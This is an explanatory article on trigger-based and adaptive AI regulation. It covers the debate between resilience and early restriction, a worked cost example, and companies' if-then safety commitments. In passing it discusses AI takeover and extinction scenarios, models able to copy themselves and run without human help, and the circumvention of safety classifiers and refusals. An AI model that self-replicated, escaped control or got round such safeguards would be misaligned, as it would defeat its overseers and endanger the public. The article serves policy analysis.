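# Adaptive and trigger-based AI regulation

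## What are hedging and resilience, and what lies between them?

Trigger-based AI regulation keeps developers' duties light until a measured quantity, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous skills, crosses a preset threshold, after which stricter duties apply. It is a form of adaptive regulation, in which rules have a built-in way to change as evidence comes in, such as a trigger, an expiry date or a scheduled review.

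These designs respond to the fact that nobody knows how fast AI will become dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the capabilities of general-purpose AI could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and policymakers need to account for all three cases. Hedging and resilience are two broad, competing policies for dealing with this uncertainty. Hedging means restricting AI early, and accepting the drawbacks, to guard against it becoming dangerous quickly. Resilience is society's capacity to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm from any source. Its supporters would strengthen that capacity and leave AI development mostly unrestricted.

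Either policy turns out badly if the other camp is right about the pace of AI progress. If progress is slow, early restrictions will have delayed useful products and concentrated the industry in a few firms for little gain. If it is fast, a government that spent the early years on hospital cybersecurity may have no way to stop a system that such defences cannot contain.

### The case for resilience

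The best-known statement of the resilience view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay calls AI "normal" but still puts it in a class with electricity and the internet. In its account, researchers invent methods, firms turn them into products, people take up the products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. Each stage can move only so fast. Electric dynamos were in wide use for nearly forty years before their effect appeared in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and harms arise mainly when people deploy AI, so they give less weight to the pace of laboratory research and see many points at which society can intervene.

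Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. Three consist of "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up things like early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The fourth includes competition among developers and the release of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These measures help if AI is normal technology, but they could make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor would still pursue them, cautiously and for now, while improving policymakers' "readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes".

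They reject nonproliferation, meaning limits on who may obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build models or bans on open-weight release. Knowledge of how to build such AI is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so they expect the limits will need increasingly harsh enforcement. The limits also leave many users dependent on a few models, so one flaw or theft affects everybody.

In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute carried their reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks that AI's cyber and biological risks justify "extraordinary" government action. Kapoor and Narayanan gave that word a definition. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three marks:

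- It is precautionary: it restricts an activity because of harms that people anticipate, before anyone has demonstrated them.
- It falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model burdens the company that built it and the public that would have used it, when the wrongdoer is a third party.
- It bypasses normal governance, through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

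Each of these means a measure needs stronger justification, but none rules it out. For instance, Kapoor and Narayanan place government testing of models before release fairly low on the scale, and think it could give defenders time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is historical. The US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders gained the most from them. But Kapoor and Narayanan also recall when teenagers could knock out leading e-commerce sites, and they do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default. They write that schools, hospitals and power grids are "at real risk".

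They also concede, perhaps more damagingly, that the US federal government is bad at the legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies that resilience depends on, and has done little so far. They estimate that nonproliferation can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the leading ones. That is a fair objection to relying on restrictions alone, but it also means that defences have to be ready within those few months, and they acknowledge that governments have been slow to build them.

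### The case for hedging

Narayanan and Kapoor's chief opponents are the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters whose scenario *AI 2027* also appeared in April 2025. The group predicted in that scenario that the race to build AI smarter than humans would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, as they recall in *AI 2040*. They replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor later in 2025, in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

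The disagreement is mainly about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, at the extreme without human involvement. In 2025 the forecasters expected this to begin within two to ten years and eventually produce systems that make today's judgements about what AI cannot do irrelevant. In their scenario, slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not prevent this, because the adopters that matter most are the AI companies, which already use their newest models and face little regulation, followed by governments and the military. The forecasters also doubt that spreading powerful AI widely makes a society more adaptable. They point out that a state trying to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

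The forecasters support their argument about uncertainty with the example of early March 2020, when some observers extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 cases and foresaw a pandemic, while others thought the very bad outcomes unlikely because they rested on unproven assumptions. They think any policy that sets "speculative" risks aside repeats the second group's error of treating great uncertainty as if it were proof of safety. They anticipate the objection that some scares come to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and answer that they ask only for the ordinary tools of decision-making under uncertainty. The analogy supports acting before proof arrives, but it helps less in choosing the action, because a country that took the pandemic seriously in early March could have closed its borders (a hedge) or stocked its hospitals (resilience), and would have been wise to consider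 both.

The group's own position has become firmer over time. In announcing *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommended that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. In their scenario, it arrives in 2030 without that intervention. On 1 December 2026, Eli Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group thinks it best to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international slowdown. Katja Grace (2026), who is in the same camp, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the stakes of regulating too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating too little. Her argument holds only if the danger is as large and as near as she believes.

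### What each side conceded

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The forecasters granted that AI will behave more or less as a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, which the article defines as systems that can do virtually everything the best humans do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating one part of research leaves another part as the bottleneck, and industries hand over work to AI gradually. Since the spring, three of the forecasters had also moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later, to between 2030 and 2035.

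Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". In a note to the article, they repeat an earlier admission that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

The forecasters' concession weakens their position less, because a normal period before strong AGI fits their own forecast, and they named no observation in the article that would count heavily against it. The two groups were still working together on metrics that could show which of the two futures is under way. Both think that a rapid gain in capability in secret would be dangerous, and the forecasters had already described their opponents as "maybe 75% allies". They agreed on a list of policies that includes required transparency about safety measures, independent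 audits, protection for whistleblowers, and enough expertise in government to follow what the companies are doing. Nearly all the policies on the list produce information, and very few restrict anyone. The groups' remaining disagreement is about what a government should do with that information.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since gone some way towards addressing the question of fast progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing a research organisation called STABL, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. They place many AI executives high on the first axis and low on the second, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing the technology as the main protection. In the opposite corner are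 people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan place themselves in the neglected quadrant, among people who take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously.

Resilience "must become central" there, as one part of a broad set of defences. But the first item on the new research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, to get early warning. They had barely discussed the subject in 2025.

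Evidence from late 2026 partly supports both camps. Kapoor and colleagues report rapid progress on tasks with easily verified results, but when they had AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. In a passage Lifland quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successors without human involvement but may be able to soon. Nikola Jurkovic (2026) goes further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, taking an assessment of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a sign that AI is speeding up AI research sooner than even *AI 2027* predicted.

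### Rules that wait for a signal

A trigger changes what someone must do, which an early warning alone does not. It consists of an indicator (the quantity being monitored), a threshold (the value at which the rule changes), and the response that follows. The indicator might be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It might also be the result of a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer network. The rules usually concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

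*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, contains an early and clear statement of the idea. It calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. A government can adopt such a policy without first settling who is right about how fast AI will progress. The strict duties will apply soon if the forecasters are right, and seldom or never if Narayanan and Kapoor are.

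Such a rule does better than an immediate ban on the three marks of an extraordinary intervention, though not perfectly. It is less precautionary because a demonstrated capability is stronger evidence than a forecast, even if no harm has yet occurred. A legislature can debate it in calm conditions, which answers the objection that extraordinary interventions bypass governance. But the burden still falls on developers rather than on those who would misuse the model.

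Several instruments share this logic or supplement it:

- An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or work stops until they are.
- A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A review clause obliges some body to re-examine a rule by a set date or after a set event.
- A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a firm may test a product with some rules relaxed.
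- An emergency power lets an authority order an urgent measure, such as shutting down a system, without the procedure that a normal decision requires.
- A pacing rule sets the speed at which companies may develop more capable AI, for example by making them wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

Supporters present the conditional approach as common ground. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) introduced if-then commitments to a policy audience as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Amodei, who considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open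 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, arguing that society may need "the option to buy time". But Anton Leicht's *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) describes a "fragile consensus" for pacing in Washington and San Francisco, with no shared idea of what it would mean in practice.

People in both camps reject the middle position. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that compromise was "unlikely to work", because some measures that would contain a superintelligence make the risks of normal AI worse, and vice versa. In a guide to their views that September, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they warned that mixing the two worldviews risks an inconsistent hodgepodge. This objection is stronger against doing a little of everything at once than against a trigger, which puts the policies in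 sequence. Their own advice to stay ready to change course is similar to a trigger. But sequencing fails when a step is irreversible, such as the release of an open-weight model, which a developer can't undo if a threshold is crossed later.

On the hedging side, Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against a conditional rule that lets a company deploy a model only if outside auditors accept its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects. He also predicts capture, in which a rule or regulator comes to serve the interests of those it governs or those who wield it. He argues that because nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is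 safe, and the pressure to continue is strong, auditors would end up approving whatever the companies were going to do.

Governments can also misuse a rule. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of a badly drafted mechanism that lets a government slow every company except one it favours.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged that a maximum level of risk, enforced by independent assessors, would be the ideal regime if a government could run it well. Their colleague Westover objects partly because he wants limits that apply immediately, while researchers work out how to assess the risk.

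## When is waiting for a signal better than acting now?

The argument for waiting has five premises:

1. Uncertainty about the danger will shrink as AI develops.
2. Rules written today will be costly, or will probably be wrong.
3. A measurable signal will appear before serious harm does.
4. A response that begins after the signal can still prevent the harm.
5. The people who promised the response will carry it out.

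The first two are reasons to wait, and the other three make waiting safe.

Waiting for uncertainty to shrink helps only if someone learns the answer before the harm occurs. In 2024 an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that ideally nobody will ever have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. The evidence therefore has to come from an earlier sign, such as a test in which a model guides an amateur through making a biological weapon. The AI researcher David Krueger doubts that such signs will be enough. In *Stop AI Now* he argues that the trends people extrapolate track the wrong things, and that a better learning algorithm could suddenly break those trends. He also worries that people who concentrate on weapons and hacking will miss dangers nobody has thought of. People can expect harm without knowing what form it will take, just as a weak chess player can be sure of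 losing to a strong one without knowing how.

The premise about early rules is easier to defend. The Transformer article argued that it was too early to write particular if-then commitments into law, because people knew too little about which capabilities to look for, how to test for them and how to reduce the risk. It still called for a law soon that would make companies adopt commitments and keep them, because legislators who began only after a model had crossed a line might need another 24 months. But the premise applies only to expensive rules, so it gives no reason to delay "no regret" measures such as incident reporting.

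Krueger objects that a plan to stop later needs three things to go right. Someone has to know where the danger begins, development has to stop before that point, and nobody can remove the means of stopping it in the meantime. He is not optimistic about any of them. These conditions correspond closely to premises 3 to 5, which are also the most disputed. Researchers disagree about how much warning tests can give, and the Transformer article cited reports of rushed safety testing at OpenAI as a reason not to rely on voluntary promises.

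### Keeping the choice open

Economists use the term option value for what someone gains by being able to decide later, with better information. A government that has not yet restricted AI can do so next year if the news is bad, and it avoids the losses that restriction would cause if the news is good. Waiting has this value only if the news arrives while the government can still act on it.

David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, they have built their businesses and habits around it, and changing it tends to be slow and expensive. For example, by the time the harm from traffic was obvious, people had laid out whole cities for driving.

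Krueger thinks AI is becoming harder to stop every day, as companies get richer, data centres multiply and more of the economy depends on it. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, adds that AI able to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, since progress there is easier to measure. If one person in a garage can then do what used to take a team of PhDs, inspectors will struggle to find secret projects. But Dickens also notes that many people already dislike AI, and if it takes their jobs, they may demand a pause strongly enough to outweigh the commercial pressure.

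A trigger is meant to avoid the dilemma by splitting the decision in two. Legislators pass the rule early, while the industry has less to lose, and it takes effect later, when a test shows the danger. To keep the option of acting later, a regulator needs not only the statute but also people who can detect when the threshold is crossed, and the authority and technical means to halt development. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He finds the case for having brakes quite strong, but is less sure about when governments should use them.

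In *AI pause the case for ASAP* (2026), Katja Grace argues for pausing as soon as possible. She expects a first pause to make a second one much easier, because it would build the machinery and show a discouraged public that institutions can steer technology. She adds that nobody should want to attempt the most important action in the world for the first time when it matters. Several readers compared her argument with the experience of COVID-19. One doubted that the world is better prepared for a pandemic than it was in 2020, because opponents of the restrictions have since had time to organise. Another cited the speed at which the United States developed and distributed vaccines as a model for next time. A third gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely, since a pause with no visible benefit could discredit the idea. The pandemic supports that caution, because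 it left resentment as well as useful experience.

### A worked example

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not measured ones, shows how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose that AI has a 0.2 chance of developing a dangerous capability, which would cause a loss of 1,000. Early regulation costs 50 and eliminates the loss. Resilience halves the loss and, for simplicity, is assumed to cost nothing, so relying on it alone has an expected cost of 0.2 × 500 = 100.

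The third policy is a trigger, with resilience as a fallback. Its expected cost has three parts:

- Monitoring costs 5 in every case.
- False alarms occur in 10% of the worlds where AI is safe, and each one brings in regulation costing 50. That adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.
- In the dangerous worlds, the trigger works with probability r, and society pays 50 for regulation. Otherwise it suffers the halved loss of 500. That adds 0.2 × [50r + 500(1 − r)] = 100 − 90r.

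The total is 109 − 90r. The table compares the three policies, and repeats the exercise for a loss ten times as large.

| | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of acting now | 50 | 50 |
| Expected cost of resilience alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of a trigger plus resilience | 109 − 90r | 1,009 − 990r |
| The trigger beats acting now if r exceeds | about 0.66 | about 0.97 |
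| The trigger beats resilience alone if r exceeds | 0.1 | about 0.01 |

A perfect trigger would cost 19, which is 31 less than acting now. This difference is the option value of waiting. It doesn't depend on the size of the loss, because it comes from the safe worlds, where society avoids paying for regulation. The harm from a failed trigger, however, grows with the loss. If the loss is 1,000, a failed trigger leaves society 450 worse off than early regulation would have, and waiting is better only if the trigger fails in less than about a third of the dangerous worlds. If the loss is 10,000, the difference is 4,950 and the limit falls to 3%.

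This is why people who expect catastrophe distrust triggers. Someone who accepts the larger estimate of the loss could believe that a trigger would work nine times in ten and still, without contradiction, prefer to regulate now.

An r of 0.9 would also be hard to achieve, because r combines three of the premises: the signal has to come in time, the response has to work, and somebody has to carry it out. If each has a 0.9 chance, given that the one before it held, r is about 0.73, which is high enough to make waiting better if the loss is the smaller one. At 0.8 each, r falls to 0.51 and acting now is better. For the larger loss, each chance has to be about 0.99 to make waiting better.

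People who think the danger is unlikely have a different reason to be unenthusiastic about triggers. If the chance of a dangerous capability is 0.02 and the loss is 1,000, resilience alone costs 10, while even a perfect trigger costs 10.9, mostly for monitoring and false alarms. The difference is small enough that they might well accept a trigger as insurance or as a political compromise. Karnofsky relies on similar reasoning in his paper for the Carnegie Endowment, where he predicts that sceptics will see an if-then commitment as little more than a duty to run tests.

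Karnofsky also suggests raising r by applying the safeguards when tests show that a model is getting close to the dangerous capability, without waiting for clear proof. Such a buffer causes more false alarms. If false alarms rose from 10% to 30% of safe worlds, the expected cost would rise by 8. With a loss of 1,000, the buffer would be worthwhile if it raised r by about 0.09. With a loss of 10,000, an increase of less than 0.01 would be enough. The people most worried about AI should therefore want very sensitive triggers, if they accept triggers at all.

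The example favors early regulation by assuming that it removes the whole loss. Suppose instead that a rule written today would miss a fifth of the danger, because nobody yet knows what to guard against, while a later rule would miss none. With a loss of 10,000, acting now would then cost 250 even with resilience as a fallback, and the trigger would have to work only about 77% of the time, instead of 97%, for waiting to be better. So the second premise matters a great deal even to people who expect catastrophe.

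### The argument from unequal errors

Many supporters of early restriction share Grace's view that regulating too little is by far the worse error. A commenter on the blog post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* argued that if humanity is too cautious, it has "a thousand years to correct that", but if it is not cautious enough and loses control of AI, everyone dies. The commenter also thought that an advanced AI was much more likely to have the wrong aims than society was to remain stuck without advanced AI forever.

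This is also an argument about option value. Supporters of triggers want to postpone restriction, while Grace's side wants to postpone building more powerful AI because doing so might be irreversible. The general advice to keep one's options open doesn't settle which side is right.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, an essay discussed online in January 2026, uses a much lower estimate of the danger. It argues that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify urgent investigation and precautions. It leaves open what the precautions should be, which is wise given the numbers above. With a chance of 0.01 and a loss of 10,000, the loss from acting now is still 50, and a trigger is better whenever r exceeds about 0.2. A small chance of a great loss is a good reason to do something, but the case for restricting AI immediately is much stronger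 when the chance is also large.

Grace's essay on pausing relies more on the difficulty of timing than on the size of the loss. She thinks that some models already seem somewhat dangerous, that nobody can tell how dangerous the newest ones are, and that stopping will take a while once people decide to stop, so anyone who waits until they are confident will start too late. Some readers thought she overstated the delay. One guessed that the US government could get 80% of the way to a pause by telling the large laboratories to stop and settling the details afterwards. Another took recent action against AI companies as evidence that the government can move fast. Both were discussing a pause within the United States and agreed that a lasting arrangement would be harder.

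### What restraint costs

The asymmetry is weaker if early restriction also has large downsides or is hard to undo. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI that can replace human labour would make the economy grow at least ten times as fast, so a pause would hold back most other technology as well. That makes delay considerably more harmful, but it doesn't reduce the loss if the AI is dangerous.

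Carlsmith weighs waiting against acting now by starting with an ideal pause in AI development, which everyone obeys and which ends when it should. Even during such a pause, people would go on dying of things that a safe superintelligence might have prevented, a risk he puts at about 0.75% per person per year. Civilisation would also remain exposed to engineered pandemics and nuclear war, a risk he puts at about 0.1% per year. Another year of delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) by at least 0.1 percentage points, for those who care mainly about humanity's long-term survival, or 1 percentage point, for those who count only people alive today. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

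Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considers only people now alive and arrives at a shorter delay, of a few years at most. On both accounts, how fast the risk is falling matters more than how high it is. Carlsmith therefore criticises both advocates who would pause over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast delay reduces it and those who would lift a pause only after a formal proof of safety.

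A restriction that requires proof of safety can outlast its reason. Grace's earlier essay, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), included the option of halting whole categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, and noted that this might end work on some systems permanently. That would be correct for a system that can never be safe, but if a system is safe and this is hard to prove, the lost benefits would grow every year. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses as one way to keep the institutions of restraint from becoming entrenched. He also prefers standing rules to a one-time pause. These rules would apply again at each new level of capability and give developers a realistic way to meet the standard and continue.

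The most common objection to waiting is that rivals may not wait. Carlsmith answers part of it with an example of two countries. Suppose one believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, it should rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and winning may not be worth that. Each side can have good reason to hold back as long as it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example depends on both countries believing in the danger, and a government that does not believe in it will press ahead anyway.

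Restraint also becomes less effective with time. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow the research behind this trend, and AI that does research might speed it up. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition of countries could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips, but that pauses lasting decades may be impossible.

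Carlsmith's greatest concern is the concentration of power. A national regulator can approve AI systems without building any, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. International review is much harder between hostile countries, because reviewers would have to see the leading projects' secrets and each government would suspect them of passing those secrets on. The alternatives he describes, such as a single shared project or one country powerful enough to impose the rules on everyone, would give a few people control over both the technology and the decision to continue developing it. Restraint could also cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states.

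All these objections imply that the worked example sets the burden of regulation too low at 50. If the burden were 200 and the loss 1,000, acting now would be worse than resilience alone, and a trigger would beat both whenever r exceeded 0.35. With a loss of 10,000, the trigger would still have to work about 86% of the time to beat acting now. Carlsmith himself concludes that governments should make themselves able to restrain AI and should try hard to do so where safety requires it. He accepts that, as people learn more, the drawbacks of the available forms of restraint could turn out to outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains.

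## What is an if-then commitment, and have companies kept theirs?

The case for using a trigger instead of acting now depends a good deal on whether the people who promised a response carry it out. Several AI companies have published if-then commitments about their own models since 2023, and their record of keeping them is mixed. Anthropic kept a demanding promise in May 2025, when it could not rule out that a new model would help people make weapons. But in February 2026, before ever having to act on it, the company withdrew its best-known promise, which was to stop work if its safeguards were not ready.

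### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky helped to develop the idea in 2023, and he worked through one example in his paper for the Carnegie Endowment. (He is not a neutral party: he is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company.)

The example starts from the fear that an AI model could serve as an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of them want to. That small overlap protects the public, and a model that gave expert advice to anyone who asked would remove the protection.

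The tripwire capability is the ability that brings the stricter rule into force. Karnofsky sets it at the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He adds that the person might have a college education, six months and $50,000, but no relevant expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10%. Without such details, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same model had the capability.

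The ideal test would give the model to a group of people like this and see whether they succeeded more often than a group without it. Nobody can run that test, since it would involve making and releasing weapons, so Karnofsky describes some substitutes:

- Participants attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous agent. This is informative, but slow and expensive.
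- A human expert plays the part of a future model over a chat channel. The transcripts show where novices need help, and researchers can build quicker tests from them.
- Testers ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Most testing in 2024 was of this kind.

A model that does badly on the easy questions is probably a long way from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it poorly, or overrate it because it has memorised similar problems.

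Karnofsky wants a safety margin below the tripwire because of these weaknesses in the tests. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer in scale. The company dropped the number in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The model's protections must reliably stop determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and the developer must store the model's weights (its trained parameters) where terrorists are highly unlikely to be able to steal them, because anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. A "red team" of testers checks the first safeguard by trying to break it, and they approve it only if they fail.

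If the developer cannot provide both safeguards, it must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, it would have to pause development once tests showed a model getting close to the dangerous capability. Without this default, the safeguards would be only a plan. The restriction lasts until the safeguards are good enough, however long that takes. That is sensible if the danger is real, but it also gives a company that is losing money a growing incentive to accept an imperfect safeguard.

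The company usually makes that decision itself. In 2024, two companies' policies gave the board or the wider staff some part in major decisions and mentioned plans for outside audits. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and thought regulation would have to take over. He also suggested early commitments could include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a less careful rival was close to building something more capable. The clause protects careful companies from being overtaken, but it weakens the promise most in a close race, when companies are more tempted to cut corners.

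In a second paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) asked which capabilities should serve as tripwires. Such a capability should be one that could plausibly lead to harm and might emerge fairly soon. It should pose a very large risk, such as a substantial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to build, since a company can adopt easy ones straight away.

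These criteria exclude many real harms. An AI that is good at fraud would probably cause some early losses, after which banks would improve their detection, so society could adapt without a tripwire. In the terms of the wider debate, Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for cases in which resilience would come too late. His six candidates are:

- advising a novice on weapons of mass destruction
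- helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging chemical or biological weapons
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of serious software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

For each one he wants a "limit eval", the hardest test anyone could realistically run, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passed, he thinks the developer should assume the danger is probably real, because no practical test could then show otherwise.

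### The first promises

Karnofsky and METR developed the idea under the name "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. Its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms, required stronger protection as models became more capable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks.

In May 2024, in connection with the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable and explain how they would stay below it. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. By March 2026, eleven companies besides Anthropic had frameworks of this kind, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI.

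Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy in October 2024 and found several lapses, which its policy page still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic prompting techniques that can bring out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged that none of this had created much risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

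A more important change that month concerned models able to copy themselves and keep running without human help. Under the 2023 policy, such a model would have triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically trigger the safeguards. It explained that it no longer thought such abilities, at the level first considered, called for ASL-3. Anthropic may well be right, but it made the change only thirteen months after its first policy.

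### The safeguards of May 2025

The clearest case of a company keeping an if-then commitment came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help a novice produce a chemical or biological weapon. It had not shown that the model could do this, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. These safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content), rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

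In its announcement of version 3 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that the commitment pushed it to develop better classifiers and that the safeguards proved affordable. This is good evidence that a promise made in advance can change what a company does, and that a company can act on a warning without waiting for proof. It is weaker evidence about commitments that are harder to keep, because Anthropic could meet this one without stopping work.

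Anthropic also relaxed the requirement shortly before it had to meet it. The security standard had never covered the most sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. On 14 May 2025 the company excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee who decided to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone finding a general way around the model's restrictions than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but it is less convincing because Anthropic made the change so soon before it had to meet the standard.

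Nobody found out whether the alarm had been justified, either. By February 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that it was high. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, and it admits that its uncertainty weakened its case.

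### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously ruled out releasing any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing "high" risk models with appropriate precautions. This overstates the change, because the 2023 limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, according to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper. A dangerous model with good enough protections could therefore already have been rated "medium" and released.

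The new version sorts models by capability instead. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability, which could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, also needs them during development.

The more important addition is a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promises first to confirm that the overall risk has changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The rationale is that once a dangerous system is available, a second one adds less danger than the first did. But if several companies adopt such a clause, the least careful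 of them can set the standard for the rest.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary written at the time, found the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. Its main complaint was that OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". More generally, a promise to "sufficiently minimise" a risk constrains a company only if someone else can judge what is sufficient.

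### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks acceptable. Version 3, published on 24 February, removed that wording. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding requirements, including protecting model weights from state-level thieves, are now in the second group.

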